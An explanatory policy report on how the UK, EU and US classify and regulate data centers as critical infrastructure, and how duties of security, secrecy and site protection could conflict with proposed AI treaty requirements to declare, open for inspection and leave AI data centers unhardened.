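# Data centers as critical national infrastructure and the transparency demands of AI treaties

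## What is critical national infrastructure, and what could a treaty on AI ask of a data center?

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and supplies them with electricity, cooling and network connections. In recent years, governments have begun to classify data centers as critical national infrastructure (CNI), a category that already includes power stations, waterworks and hospitals. Most countries outside Britain call it "critical infrastructure". The United Kingdom gave data centers this status in September 2024. The status brings duties, immediately or through later legislation, to keep the sites running, guard information about them and protect them physically.

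Over the same years, researchers and campaigners have proposed international agreements to limit or supervise the most powerful AI systems. Many of these would require a state to tell its treaty partners where its AI data centers are and let them check. Some would also require it to leave the sites unfortified. No treaty known to be in force in December 2026 requires any of this. Of the domestic measures on critical infrastructure, some are in force, some have only just passed a legislature, and some are still bills.

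### The AI data center

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, defines an AI data center as one or more neighboring buildings that share a hardware owner or a facility operator and run hardware specialized for AI. It generally counts buildings as neighboring if they are less than 10 km apart. The hardware is mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built to draw images and now used to train and run AI models. Some companies use their own designs, such as Google's TPUs.

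The chips must exchange data very fast, so operators pack them close together. One widely used Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and draws more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly draws about 10. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* attributes the unusual design of these sites to that density. Moving air cannot carry away so much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and transfers the heat to water. Large chillers or cooling towers outside the building then release it. Switches and cables connect the racks so that many thousands of chips can work on one job. Power comes from the grid, gas turbines on or near the site, or both, with diesel generators as backup.

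A data center's size is usually measured in megawatts, because electricity limits how many chips it can run. Epoch AI measures this power at four nested levels: the GPUs, the servers that contain them, all the computing equipment including network switches, and the whole facility including cooling and lighting. The third level is called "IT power", and British legislation sets its thresholds using a similar measure, the rated IT load. Cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 percent to IT power. The other common measure of size is the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, an older AI chip used as a reference for newer ones.

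The largest known site on both measures is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to the company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI puts it at 1,246 megawatts of IT power and about 1.475 million H100-equivalents. By comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The site has fewer physical chips than H100-equivalents because one new chip does the work of several old ones. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (August 2026) lists three batches totaling at least 440,000 Nvidia chips. At that time the site had 946 megawatts and 1.112 million H100-equivalents, or roughly two and a half per chip. Three companies were using the chips (SpaceXAI itself, Anthropic and Cursor), so an owner who declares such a site to a foreign government also discloses something about its customers.

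### A label or a law

The British government defines infrastructure as critical national infrastructure (CNI) if its loss or compromise could do major harm to essential services, taking into account loss of life and economic and social effects, or could significantly affect national security, defense or the functioning of the state. The definition covers buildings, networks, processes and the workers who run them. A lead government department for each sector decides what counts as critical.

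A data center that holds hospital records plainly meets this test, but size alone is not enough. *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, the UK government's press release announcing its 2024 decision, emphasized health records, financial data and the photographs on people's phones. A site that only trains new AI models is a harder case, because it could stop for a week without any patient or bank customer noticing. Such a site would seem to count as critical either under the national security part of the test or because the government has designated the whole sector, as the UK did.

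A government can designate a sector or site as critical without creating any legal duties. The House of Commons Library's *Data centres* (2025), a briefing for members of Parliament, says that the British designation does not in itself place any new requirement on data centers. It gave the sector help, including a team of officials to watch for threats and priority access to the security agencies. British spaceflight rules, however, attach legal duties to the same label. Once a minister determines that a space site is critical national infrastructure, the license holder must take appropriate and proportionate measures against security risks and cooperate with the government's security bodies.

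Singapore has legislated directly. Its parliament passed a Digital Infrastructure Bill in October 2026 that will require about two-thirds of the country's 70 data centers to have a license, according to Lee's *Major data centres to meet strict security, resilience rules* (2026). The regulator will be able to fine companies up to S$1 million or 10 percent of their Singapore turnover. Britain is between the two positions. Regulations from 2018 already cover some data centers indirectly, such as those that telecoms companies and utilities run for themselves, and a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover larger sites generally. The House of Commons was considering House of Lords amendments to that bill on 24 November 2026, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

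When a government signs a treaty, it can revise its own decision to label data centers critical infrastructure, but an operator under a statutory duty must keep obeying the statute until the legislature changes it or adds an exception.

### Three duties at home

The domestic rules differ in detail, but most of what they demand of an operator comes under three heads.

- **Keep the service running.** The operator must prepare for power failures, cyberattacks, equipment faults and bad weather, so that the people who depend on the site lose as little as possible.
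- **Guard information.** The operator and the government must keep details that would help an attacker, such as layouts, security arrangements and known weaknesses, away from people who have no need of them.
- **Protect the site.** The operator must defend the place itself against attack, theft and spying, through fences and guards, checks on staff and similar measures, which together go by the name of protective security.

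The industry had standards for keeping data centers running well before governments took an interest. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, grades data centers in four tiers. According to the House of Commons Library, the lowest tier allows 28.8 hours of downtime a year and the highest allows 26 minutes, which a site can achieve only by duplicating every critical component. Responsibility for a site is often split between the landlord and customers who rent space for their own machines, with the landlord responsible for the building and its power supply and each customer for the security of its own equipment.

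Limits on sharing information can apply to governments as well as operators. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that in October 2026 the British government put forward a commitment under its cybersecurity bill to restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Any agreement among the leading AI powers would have to include China, which is not among these partners.

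Besides fencing a data center, an operator can harden it or disperse its computing. Hardening means building or altering a site so that it survives an attack, for example by burying or armoring it. Dispersal means spreading the computing over many sites so that no single loss is decisive. Few commercial operators have had much reason to bury a data center, but a state might have one if it came to regard its AI sites as military targets.

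### Why the proposals aim at hardware

Proposed agreements on AI usually focus on chips because they are scarce, countable, and bulky in large numbers. Chips are physical objects that have to be manufactured, shipped, housed and cooled. A treaty could in principle regulate models, data or code instead, but these are files, which a person can copy in minutes and carry out of the building on a drive.

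An agreement among a few states could cover a large share of the world's AI compute (the chips and the buildings, power and networks that serve them), because the chips come from few suppliers and large data centers need a great deal of money and electricity. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei supply the chips in Epoch AI's database of worldwide sales. The Colossus 2 data center had cost an estimated $35.8 billion by August 2026. Epoch AI expected American AI data centers to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5 percent of average generation capacity in the United States and 2.5 percent in China, but about half of France's and 90 percent of Britain's.

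Large AI data centers are easy to spot in satellite photographs because their rows of giant chillers have to stand outdoors. Epoch AI has used such images, along with permits and other public records, to estimate the capacity of 99 AI data centers at a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. It also estimates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. A treaty that set its threshold at the size of one year's largest sites would therefore cover many ordinary sites a few years later.

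The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, which Epoch AI calculated from financial reports and analysts' estimates. That a private group could produce this figure is good evidence that AI compute can be counted, but the figure falls far short of the inventory a treaty would need. Epoch AI reports that its power estimate for a given site is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time, and that sites below 100 megawatts are harder to find.

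How much this matters depends on the treaty's threshold. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers rules that would apply only to the use of thousands of AI chips for several months, so that they cover the most advanced development but not smaller work. One draft treaty would instead require states to declare every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. At Colossus 2's ratio of chips to H100-equivalents, a 72-GPU rack is about 180 H100-equivalents, so the threshold is less than a tenth of a rack, which is too small for a satellite to find.

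Counting hardware also does not show how it is used. Outsiders often do not know for certain who is using a finished data center, let alone for what. Baker and colleagues therefore split verification into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that the uses a state has declared follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses. The second task means accounting for all the capacity at known sites and ruling out both hidden data centers and large scattered collections of chips. The visibility of big buildings helps most with hidden data centers. A developer who could train a powerful model across many small sites would be much less visible, although Epoch AI judged that companies would probably not need to do this over the following two years.

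### Three duties by treaty

Most of the vocabulary for AI treaties comes from arms control. A declaration is a state's formal report to a treaty partner or treaty body of what it holds and where, and it need not be public. In an inspection, outsiders visit the site to check the declaration, usually under agreed limits. Under managed access, those limits let inspectors answer their question while the host protects unrelated secrets.

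States also verify each other's compliance remotely through their own satellites, signal interception and other methods that don't require permission to enter. These methods are called national technical means. Since the 1970s, arms control treaties have often prohibited each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from using deliberate concealment to prevent verification by those means. A false roof that hides new chillers from a satellite would count as deliberate concealment, though an ordinary roof normally would not.

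These tools need supplementing for AI, because a photograph of a building does not show what its chips are computing. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between them, sensors that record data such as power use, programs for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They treat satellite images only as a supplement to these layers. The three technical layers could reveal the most about what a data center is doing, but in 2025 much of that technology still had to be built or seriously tested. The measures that rely on people could start sooner, but their results would be less certain.

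Across the proposals, a state that hosts AI data centers could owe its partners three things.

- **Declare.** The state would report its AI data centers, with their locations and capacity, to the other parties or to a treaty body.
- **Open to view and inspection.** The state would leave the sites visible to satellites and admit inspectors or monitoring devices on agreed terms.
- **Refrain from hardening.** The state would promise, in some versions only, not to bury, armor or otherwise fortify the sites.

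The promise not to harden data centers is the strangest of these to people who work in infrastructure policy, where a stronger building is a better one. The reasoning comes from deterrence. If rivals can still disable a site, its owner has a reason to keep the agreement, and the rivals have less reason to strike early because they are less afraid of losing the chance to strike later.

Some duties to protect critical infrastructure conflict with duties under an AI treaty. A duty to guard information about a site conflicts with a duty to declare it. Protection against spies conflicts with inspections and satellite monitoring, and protection against attack conflicts with a promise not to harden the site. Continuity of service is a concern in all of these conflicts, since an inspection may require an operator to halt machines, and a backup site is one more location to declare. Each conflict needs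 to be examined separately, because a clause that resolves one can leave another unresolved. For instance, a confidential declaration might keep a data center's address out of the newspapers, but it would not determine whether the owner may put the building under three meters of concrete.

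## What does critical status require of a data center in the United Kingdom?

The duties meant to accompany critical status in Britain are in a separate bill, the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill, which Parliament had nearly finished debating in early December 2026. The bill would give the state a register of data center operators and the right to inspect their buildings. Other rules, most of them older than the designation, limit who outside government may see the information in the register and the inspectors' findings.

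### The decision of September 2024

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the designation of data centers as critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024. They were the first addition to Britain's critical sectors since space and defense in 2015. In its press release, the government put them on the same footing as water, energy and the emergency services. It cited the risk to sensitive records and the danger that an IT failure could interrupt services people rely on. Operators would get priority access to security agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyberattacks. The government also promised a team of officials whose duties would include coordinating the emergency services if an incident occurred at a site.

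The government also wanted to attract investors. In the same press release, it welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data center in Hertfordshire and presented critical status as a reassurance to companies thinking of building in Britain.

The announcement specified no minimum size, regulator or penalty. By March 2026 the government was describing this as a gap. Its *Data centres* factsheet, which explains the relevant parts of the bill, says the sector had no minimum standards for cybersecurity or resilience even though nearly all economic activity depended on it.

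The factsheet's main example is from July 2022, when two data centers serving a National Health Service (NHS) trust failed in a heatwave. Most clinical IT systems at three hospitals stopped working, and the trust spent £1.4 million on unplanned technology. The failure is a better argument for backup cooling than for this bill. If the trust owned the two sites and ran them only for itself, the new data center rules would probably not cover them, because those rules start at 10 megawatts for such sites. The NHS also already came under the 2018 regulations that the bill amends.

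The sector's concentration is a stronger argument. Ten operators earn 80 percent of its revenue and control two-thirds of its live capacity, so one operator's mistake can affect many customers. About 28 percent of British businesses, and 62 percent of large ones, rely on data center services. When it introduced the bill, the government also told Parliament that criminals had begun to use data centers, external IT contractors and other suppliers as routes into essential services.

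### Which sites the bill would cover

The Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018 impose security duties on "operators of essential services" in sectors such as energy, transport and health. Clause 4 of the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025), as the government introduced it, would add data centers to the essential services. A data center operator whose site meets the threshold would become an operator of essential services without a minister having to select it. This status is separate from the critical status data centers received in 2024.

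A data center comes into scope at a rated IT load of 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if it is an enterprise data center, which its owner runs solely for its own IT needs. The government could adjust the scope as technology and the market change.

One megawatt is small for an AI site. An operator using racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts each would reach it with fewer than ten. At Colossus 2's ratio of computing capacity to power, 1 megawatt corresponds to about 1,200 H100-equivalents, which is still more than 70 times the threshold in the draft treaty mentioned earlier.

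The enterprise rule could leave a large amount of AI computing out of scope. The 10-megawatt threshold would apply to a company that trains models in its own building for its own use. If it rented part of the building to another developer, the 1-megawatt threshold would apply. The difference doesn't matter for the largest AI sites, which exceed both thresholds many times over. But if the test applies to each site separately, a company could run twenty 9-megawatt sites, with a combined capacity of more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, and none of them would be in scope. Companies are unlikely to build this way just to avoid a cybersecurity regulator, but a company or state that dispersed its computing for another reason would still be exempt.

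The bill defines a data center service as providing a physical structure with a data hall, where IT equipment is housed, connected and operated, together with supporting systems for electricity, cooling, fire control, security and resilience. The definition does not depend on what the equipment computes, so a site that only trains AI models would be in scope on the same terms as one that holds hospital records.

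Government sites are in scope too, with exceptions for national security. The bill would exclude services provided by the Security Service (MI5), the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6) or the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It would also exclude services that handle data classified "secret" or "top secret" on the government's behalf. The second exclusion could cover commercial operators that hold such data under contract. The factsheet defines the exclusions by service rather than by building, so an operator with one hall for secret data in a large commercial site might still have duties for the rest of the site.

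### What an operator would have to do

The regulator would be Ofcom, which already oversees British telecoms and broadcasting. An operator would have to notify Ofcom within three months of acquiring its new status, giving its name, address and contact information, the names of its nominated representatives, and anything else Ofcom needs to serve legal documents on it. It would also have to report significant changes.

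These details identify the regulated company and give its address, which may be a head office far from its servers. The basic list does not include the number or type of chips, the power supply, the customers or the layout of the site. Ministers could add categories through secondary legislation, which the government makes under powers in an act and which gets less parliamentary scrutiny than a bill. The register could therefore become much more informative without another act, but the initial version would be of little use for counting AI compute.

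An operator's main security duty is to take "appropriate and proportionate" technical and organizational measures against risks to the networks and information systems its service relies on. It must also prevent incidents where it can, limit their effects, and aim to keep the service going. The bill does not prescribe details such as fence height or the number of backup generators, but secondary legislation may set more detailed requirements, including for physical resilience. A statutory code of practice will guide Ofcom in judging whether an operator has done enough.

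Reporting duties are more exact, and Business Quarter describes two stages. Within 24 hours of learning of an incident, the operator sends an initial notification that identifies the organization, the affected service and the incident. Within 72 hours it sends a fuller report on the nature of the incident, its consequences and its possible effects, as far as it knows them. The NCSC receives the notifications alongside the regulator. As the law firm Hogan Lovells points out in *The UK's proposed Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, the NCSC is part of GCHQ, so an intelligence agency would learn of each reportable incident at the same time as Ofcom.

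The government proposed an unusually wide definition of an incident for data centers. It covers events that had, or "could have had", a significant effect on the operation or security of the site's networks, on the continuity of the service in the UK, or on the UK in some other way. If a chiller fails on a hot afternoon and the backup starts with a minute to spare, the operator may still have to file a report, even though no customer noticed anything. The government reasons that a regulator can learn from near misses where the next failure may come from.

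In the House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, Baroness Neville-Jones proposed a narrower rule. Her amendment, published on UK Parliament's page for the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, would have deleted "could have had" and kept only incidents that have had, are having or are likely to have a significant impact. This would spare operators some paperwork about events that did no harm, but Ofcom would know less about how close the sector comes to failure. Both versions limit the burden by covering only "significant" impacts, and ministers have left the details of that term to secondary legislation.

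After the full report, the operator would have to identify the customers the incident had probably harmed, tell them what they need to know, and keep them informed as it developed. Some of those customers will be foreign companies, so the law would require operators to send some sensitive information about critical sites out of the country. For instance, a British site that hosts an American AI developer would have to warn that developer of a breach affecting its systems.

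### What the state would gain

Ofcom could demand information, carry out inspections, interview staff and enter premises to examine the equipment. If an operator failed to comply, Ofcom could issue a formal notice, order interim security measures and impose fines, including daily fines for a continuing breach. The 2024 designation alone did not give Ofcom comparable powers over most data centers.

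These powers resemble parts of an arms control inspection, because they let an outsider walk through the data hall, look at the machines and question the people who run them. British operators will have to prepare for this whatever happens to AI treaties, so they could not reasonably object to foreign inspection on the ground that no outsider ever enters the building. They could still object that a treaty inspector might report to a rival government, whereas Ofcom's staff work for a British public authority under British law.

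Ofcom's powers also serve a limited purpose. The government describes information notices as a way to ensure that operators meet their obligations, which concern security and continuity. An Ofcom inspector could ask how a site would cope with losing a substation. It is much less clear that the government's promise to a treaty partner would allow the inspector to ask how many chips a customer used for a training run. If the government wanted Ofcom to gather treaty data, an express power would provide a clearer legal basis.

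In August 2026 the government proposed amendments that would give it further powers over data centers and other companies in critical sectors. *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior minister could order these companies, on national security grounds, to stop buying from a particular supplier, restrict their use of its products, or modify, disable or remove equipment already in place. The proposal adapts the powers Britain used to restrict Huawei equipment in its 5G networks, with fewer transparency safeguards. Ministers would publish a notice of each order, but it would need to name only the company that received the order. They could forbid that company to discuss the order, and they would have no duty to send the supplier a copy.

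These powers are clearly useful against a compromised network switch, but they could also affect treaty verification, which may depend on devices that monitor a data center's chips or the network between them. If a foreign company made such a device, a minister who suspected the device was being used for spying could apparently order its removal, and the treaty partner might see only that the data had stopped.

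### Where the bill stands

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. According to UK Parliament's record of its stages, the government introduced it in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025 and brought it back in a new session in May 2026. The Commons passed it on 16 June, and it went to the Lords the next day. A Lords committee examined it on 1 and 3 September. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments in late November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December.

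A British bill becomes an act only when both houses agree on the same text and the monarch gives Royal Assent, which is a formality. The bill is now at the late stage where the houses send disputed passages back and forth until one gives way. The main structure of the data center rules is unlikely to change, but the thresholds and duties described here come from the government's March 2026 account, before the Lords had debated the bill.

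Most of the duties would not start at Royal Assent either. The law firm Gowling WLG explains in *Regulating data centres* that secondary legislation will bring the provisions into force later, and that the government has to write new codes of practice first. Operators will have a lead-in period. The three-month deadline for notifying Ofcom depends on a site's new legal status, so it cannot start until the government brings that part of the act into force. If a negotiator had asked the British government in December 2026 for a list of the country's data center operators, the new law would therefore not yet have produced one.

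### Who may receive the information

Clause 18 of the bill governs how Ofcom and the other authorities enforcing the NIS Regulations may share what they learn. The government changed its position on the clause in two ways during 2026.

In February, the minister Kanishka Narayan moved an amendment to widen the purposes for which these authorities may share information. According to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 18* (2026), a record of the committee debate, the authorities could share information with the recipients listed in the clause in connection with either the security and resilience of network and information systems or "any other matter relating to cyber security and resilience". That is broad, but probably not broad enough for an AI treaty. A report that a rival had trained a forbidden model would concern the treaty and perhaps national security, but would relate only tenuously to the resilience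 of anyone's network.

In June, the Commons rejected by 246 votes to 162 an amendment that would have limited information sharing with overseas authorities for prosecutions, according to Valerie Vaz MP's summary of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. The transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) also includes a proposed clause that would have required ministers to review, within six months, the national security risks of foreign state ownership among the regulated companies. It was not among the three proposals the House voted on.

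The commitment mentioned earlier, to share information only within the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the Five Eyes, dates from October. Telecompaper's summary lists it separately from an amendment that the government tabled on 19 October. The summary links the amendment to helping the government understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and stop them from recurring.

The summary leaves open whose sharing the limit would restrict, what information it would cover, and whether ministers would write it into the bill or only promise to observe it. If the limit applies only to sharing under clause 18, Ofcom could not send its register to Beijing, but the Foreign Office might still declare facts the government had gathered in some other way. A limit on the whole government would be a much larger obstacle to a treaty. If the limit is only a ministerial promise, a later minister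 can withdraw it. The bill was not yet law in early December, so no version of the limit had statutory force.

The EEA has 30 members, and Switzerland and the four other Five Eyes countries bring the total to 35. The list excludes China, and it also excludes Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, which are all central to making AI chips. An international inspection agency would also be a problem, because it would not belong to any listed country and might employ nationals of many others. The government presumably drew up the list with cyber incidents in mind, and it makes sense to share information about those with close allies.

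### Keeping sites out of public view

Britain names its critical sectors but does not publish a list of the critical sites within them. Government departments write security and resilience plans for the sectors they lead, but the public has seen only summaries. Ofcom would probably not publish its register either. The stated purpose of the notification duty is to let Ofcom maintain the register, and the factsheet contains no commitment to publish it.

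The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives the public a right to request information from public authorities, including Ofcom. Section 24 lets an authority withhold information when necessary to safeguard national security. The authority must normally weigh the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy, and it may refuse even to confirm that it holds the information if national security requires that. A certificate signed by a minister is conclusive evidence that the exemption was needed, though a tribunal can review the certificate.

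Section 23 of the act is stricter because it exempts information that comes from, or relates to, the security and intelligence bodies, with no weighing of the public interest. GCHQ is outside the act, so a journalist could not use it to obtain a data center's incident report from the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ. The journalist could request Ofcom's copy of the same report, and Ofcom would need an exemption to refuse.

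Neither section mentions critical national infrastructure, so an authority could have refused to release a data center's guard rota before the sector was designated in September 2024 for the same reasons it could now. But designation helps an official argue that disclosure would endanger national security, because the government has formally classed data centers as a sector whose loss could do so. Requests about power, water and emissions usually fall under the Environmental Information Regulations 2004 instead. These also have an exception for national security, but they start from a presumption in favor of disclosure. That difference matters because a data center's power use gives a fair idea of its computing capacity.

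Operators also get advice on what to reveal. The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), a part of MI5, advises organizations on physical and personnel security. Together with the NCSC, it has issued guidance for data center owners and their customers that covers a site's location and ownership, perimeter, data halls, staff and suppliers. The guidance emphasizes "meet-me rooms", where telecoms companies connect their cables to the building's networks, because an intruder there could affect many customers at once. The NPSA also encourages organizations to check what an attacker could learn from their websites and publicity. For example, a photograph of a new control room, published to please investors, could show which access system the site uses.

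This is guidance, so an operator breaks no law by ignoring it. However, the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to disclose protected information for the benefit of a foreign power if the person knows, or ought to know, that their purpose is prejudicial to the safety or interests of the United Kingdom. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. The act also makes it a crime to enter or inspect a "prohibited place", such as a military base, for a prejudicial purpose, and inspecting includes taking photographs. Critical status does not make a data center a prohibited place, but ministers can add sites to the category by regulation.

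A government-authorized declaration would hardly count as prejudicial to British interests. An employee who gave the same facts to a foreign inspector without permission would face far greater legal risk. Several verification proposals rely on whistleblowers, and a British engineer would want to know before speaking whether the treaty had changed the criminal law.

Much about an ordinary data center is public despite the secrecy rules. Local authorities publish planning applications with site plans and building heights, and operators advertise their locations to customers, who want to know how far their data has to travel. The rules therefore protect the inside of a commercial site better than its address. They protect services run by the intelligence agencies most completely, because those services would not appear in Ofcom's register and the Freedom of Information Act does not cover the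 agencies. A treaty partner worried about secret military or intelligence AI projects would be especially interested in these sites, but the new regulator would have no record of them to share.

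## How do other governments protect data centers and information about them?

Britain has declared data centers critical infrastructure and is still writing the duties that come with that status. The European Union set both the status and the duties in a single directive. Australia already has duties in force, but only for data centers with certain kinds of customer. China lets its regulators choose which sites are critical and does not publish their choices. The United States hosts most of the leading AI developers and most of their computing, yet it has no separate critical infrastructure category for data centers and few federal rules on how to secure them. American companies also use contracts that stop local officials from discussing a project.

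### The American debate on designation

In the United States, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (April 2024), known as NSM-22, covers assets whose loss would badly damage national security, the economy, or public health and safety. It lists 16 critical sectors and gives each a federal agency that acts as the industry's daily contact and helps it manage risk. Data centers do not have their own sector. The memorandum directs federal officials rather than companies, so adding a data center sector would bring operators federal attention and help before any legal duty.

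The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) slightly overstates the effect of this omission in saying that it leaves no federal agency responsible for studying new risks to data centers or leading the response to an attack on one. Data centers and cloud services already fall partly under the communications sector and partly under information technology, as Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, explained in written testimony that Congress published with that of Visner (2026). The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is responsible for both sectors through its cyber agency, CISA. But outsiders cannot tell how CISA treats data centers. Its latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. The agency gave congressional auditors a newer one in September 2025 but does not appear to have put it online.

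Both men testified before a House of Representatives subcommittee on 29 April 2026, a month after Iranian drones struck Amazon data centers in the Gulf. The hearing's purpose was to examine whether DHS has the powers, resources and structure to defend communications and IT systems, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Subcommittee Chairman Ogles Announces Hearing on Combating Cyber Threats to Telecom Networks* (2026). Members also asked the witnesses whether data centers should have a separate designation, and CyberScoop's *Congress, industry ponder government posture for protecting data centers* reports their answers. Robert Mayer of USTelecom, a trade group, saw a benefit in giving data center companies their own coordinating council. Montgomery suggested a sector that combined data centers with cloud providers, because the same companies often own both. Samuel Visner,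 who chairs an organization that shares warnings about threats to space systems, thought it essential to treat data centers as critical in some way. Scott Algeier, who runs a similar organization for the IT industry, took no position and noted that data centers already take part in the existing discussions.

Montgomery's best evidence that data centers need more attention is an October 2025 outage, when an internal fault in one Amazon Web Services region interrupted payment apps, airlines and global banks for less than a day. But a new sector for data centers would be only as useful as the agency in charge of it, and Montgomery's figures for CISA are discouraging. In key areas, 40 percent of its posts were vacant, and the president's budget proposed cutting its funding by another $707 million. In writing, Montgomery asked Congress only to make CISA explain where data centers fit among the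 existing sectors, and he formally recommended a new sector for space systems rather than data centers.

The United States has since discussed designation but has not decided on it. The House's *Data Infrastructure Risk Reduction Act* (2026), a bill introduced on 7 May, would require a federal strategy to defend data centers and protect the communities around them. The last recorded action on the bill was its referral to two committees the same day. In August the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a broader AI sector, led by CISA, that would cover models, companies, chips and data centers. There were still 16 critical infrastructure sectors at that point. In CyberScoop's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*, former DHS official Matt Hayden predicts a turf war over who would run another one.

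In July, DHS launched a program called ANCHOR-CI, which lets the director of CISA add individual companies to existing sectors. An AI data center operator could therefore join the system without any public decision about data centers as a class. NSM-22 may also change. Wiley Connect's *Trump EO on Preparedness and Resilience Could Signal Major Shifts* describes a March 2025 executive order that required officials to review the memorandum and other critical infrastructure policies by that September.

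For now, owners largely decide how to secure American data centers. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) found no sign in April that the Trump administration wanted new security requirements for the sites. CISA had begun to study how a data center failure might spread to sectors such as healthcare, but the work stopped during a partial government shutdown. The federal rules that apply to data centers mostly concern foreigners. The law firm WilmerHale's guide for developers, *Data Center Security* (2026), lists reviews of foreign investment and real estate, a Justice Department program that limits some foreign access to sensitive data, and export controls on advanced chips. None of these is mainly about keeping the service running. Federal agencies' own data centers have had common security and reliability standards under a 2023 law,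 but TechRadar's *A key US data center law covering security and sustainability* reported that the law was due to expire on 30 September 2026 with no apparent replacement.

### What American governments keep secret

NSM-22 directs CISA to identify the organizations whose failure could cause national damage across several sectors, and to keep its list of them from the public. The list names organizations rather than buildings, so even an official with a copy would not have an inventory of data centers.

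The main federal protection for information about individual sites dates from 2002. Under the U.S. Code (2024), a company that volunteers information about critical infrastructure to a federal agency can attach a short statement asking for protection. The information, including the company's name, is then exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. Nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent, and states and cities that receive it may not release it under their own public-records laws. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authority loses their job and faces up to a year in prison, a fine, or both. The statute uses a general definition of critical infrastructure rather than NSM-22's list of sectors, so a data center can benefit from it without a designation.

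This protection covers only what the company submits voluntarily. It excludes anything submitted to obtain a permit or during regulatory proceedings, so the drawings in a planning file do not qualify. The criminal penalty applies to federal officers and employees, not to the company's own engineers. Other people may still use information they obtain independently. If an AI treaty led Congress to require data center owners to report their chips, those reports would not be voluntary, so Congress would have to write a separate secrecy rule for them.

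State public-records laws matter more to most residents, because state and local governments approve the sites. Texas makes documents confidential if they give technical details of how particular critical infrastructure is vulnerable to terrorism. Pennsylvania lets an agency withhold building plans that would create a vulnerability by revealing the location or layout of critical systems, such as power, ventilation or communications. Virginia exempts proprietary information that a business gives officials under a promise of confidentiality during economic development talks. The Texas and Pennsylvania rules guard against attacks, and a treaty partner might accept them as reasonable, but Virginia's protects a company's bargaining position.

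Many states have gone further than the federal government by designating data centers as critical infrastructure. According to *Your Questions Answered*, an explainer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) (John, 2026), this allows prosecutors to pursue domestic terrorism charges against people who protest at the sites. Meanwhile, federal law still places few requirements on data center operators.

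### The European Union and Germany

The EU's NIS2 directive on network and information security lists providers of data center services under its "sectors of high criticality". Member states must implement the directive through national laws, which impose the duties on companies. NIS2 generally covers companies with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and assets above €10 million, regardless of the size of their individual data centers.

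A covered company must manage risks to its systems and their physical surroundings. It must report significant incidents on the same 24-hour and 72-hour schedule as in the British bill, and send a final report a month after the second notice. For the most important companies, national law must allow fines of up to €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The preamble to NIS2 excludes data centers that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI developer that trained models in its own building would therefore fall outside the data center category. If it also sold computing power to others, it would probably count as a cloud provider, which NIS2 covers separately. The British bill would cover the same building if it reached 10 megawatts.

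The EU adopted the Critical Entities Resilience Directive alongside NIS2 in December 2022 to address threats such as sabotage and natural disasters. The directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify their critical entities, which can include data center providers. However, Article 8 exempts digital infrastructure from the directive's main duties because NIS2 already covers that sector. Data centers are also exempt from "advisory missions", in which the European Commission sends a team to assess the protection of an entity that provides essential services to six or more member states. These missions are about the closest thing EU law has to an international inspection of critical infrastructure.

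EU institutions know surprisingly little about individual sites from these two laws. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, keeps a registry of data center providers with their names, contact details and the addresses of their legal establishments. Like the planned British register, it could give a head office and omit the data halls. Under the resilience directive, a member state tells the Commission how many critical entities it has identified in each sector but does not have to name them. Governments may also withhold information if releasing it would harm their essential security interests. A treaty body that wanted an inventory would have to get it from national capitals. (Separate EU rules on energy reporting do collect data about individual sites.)

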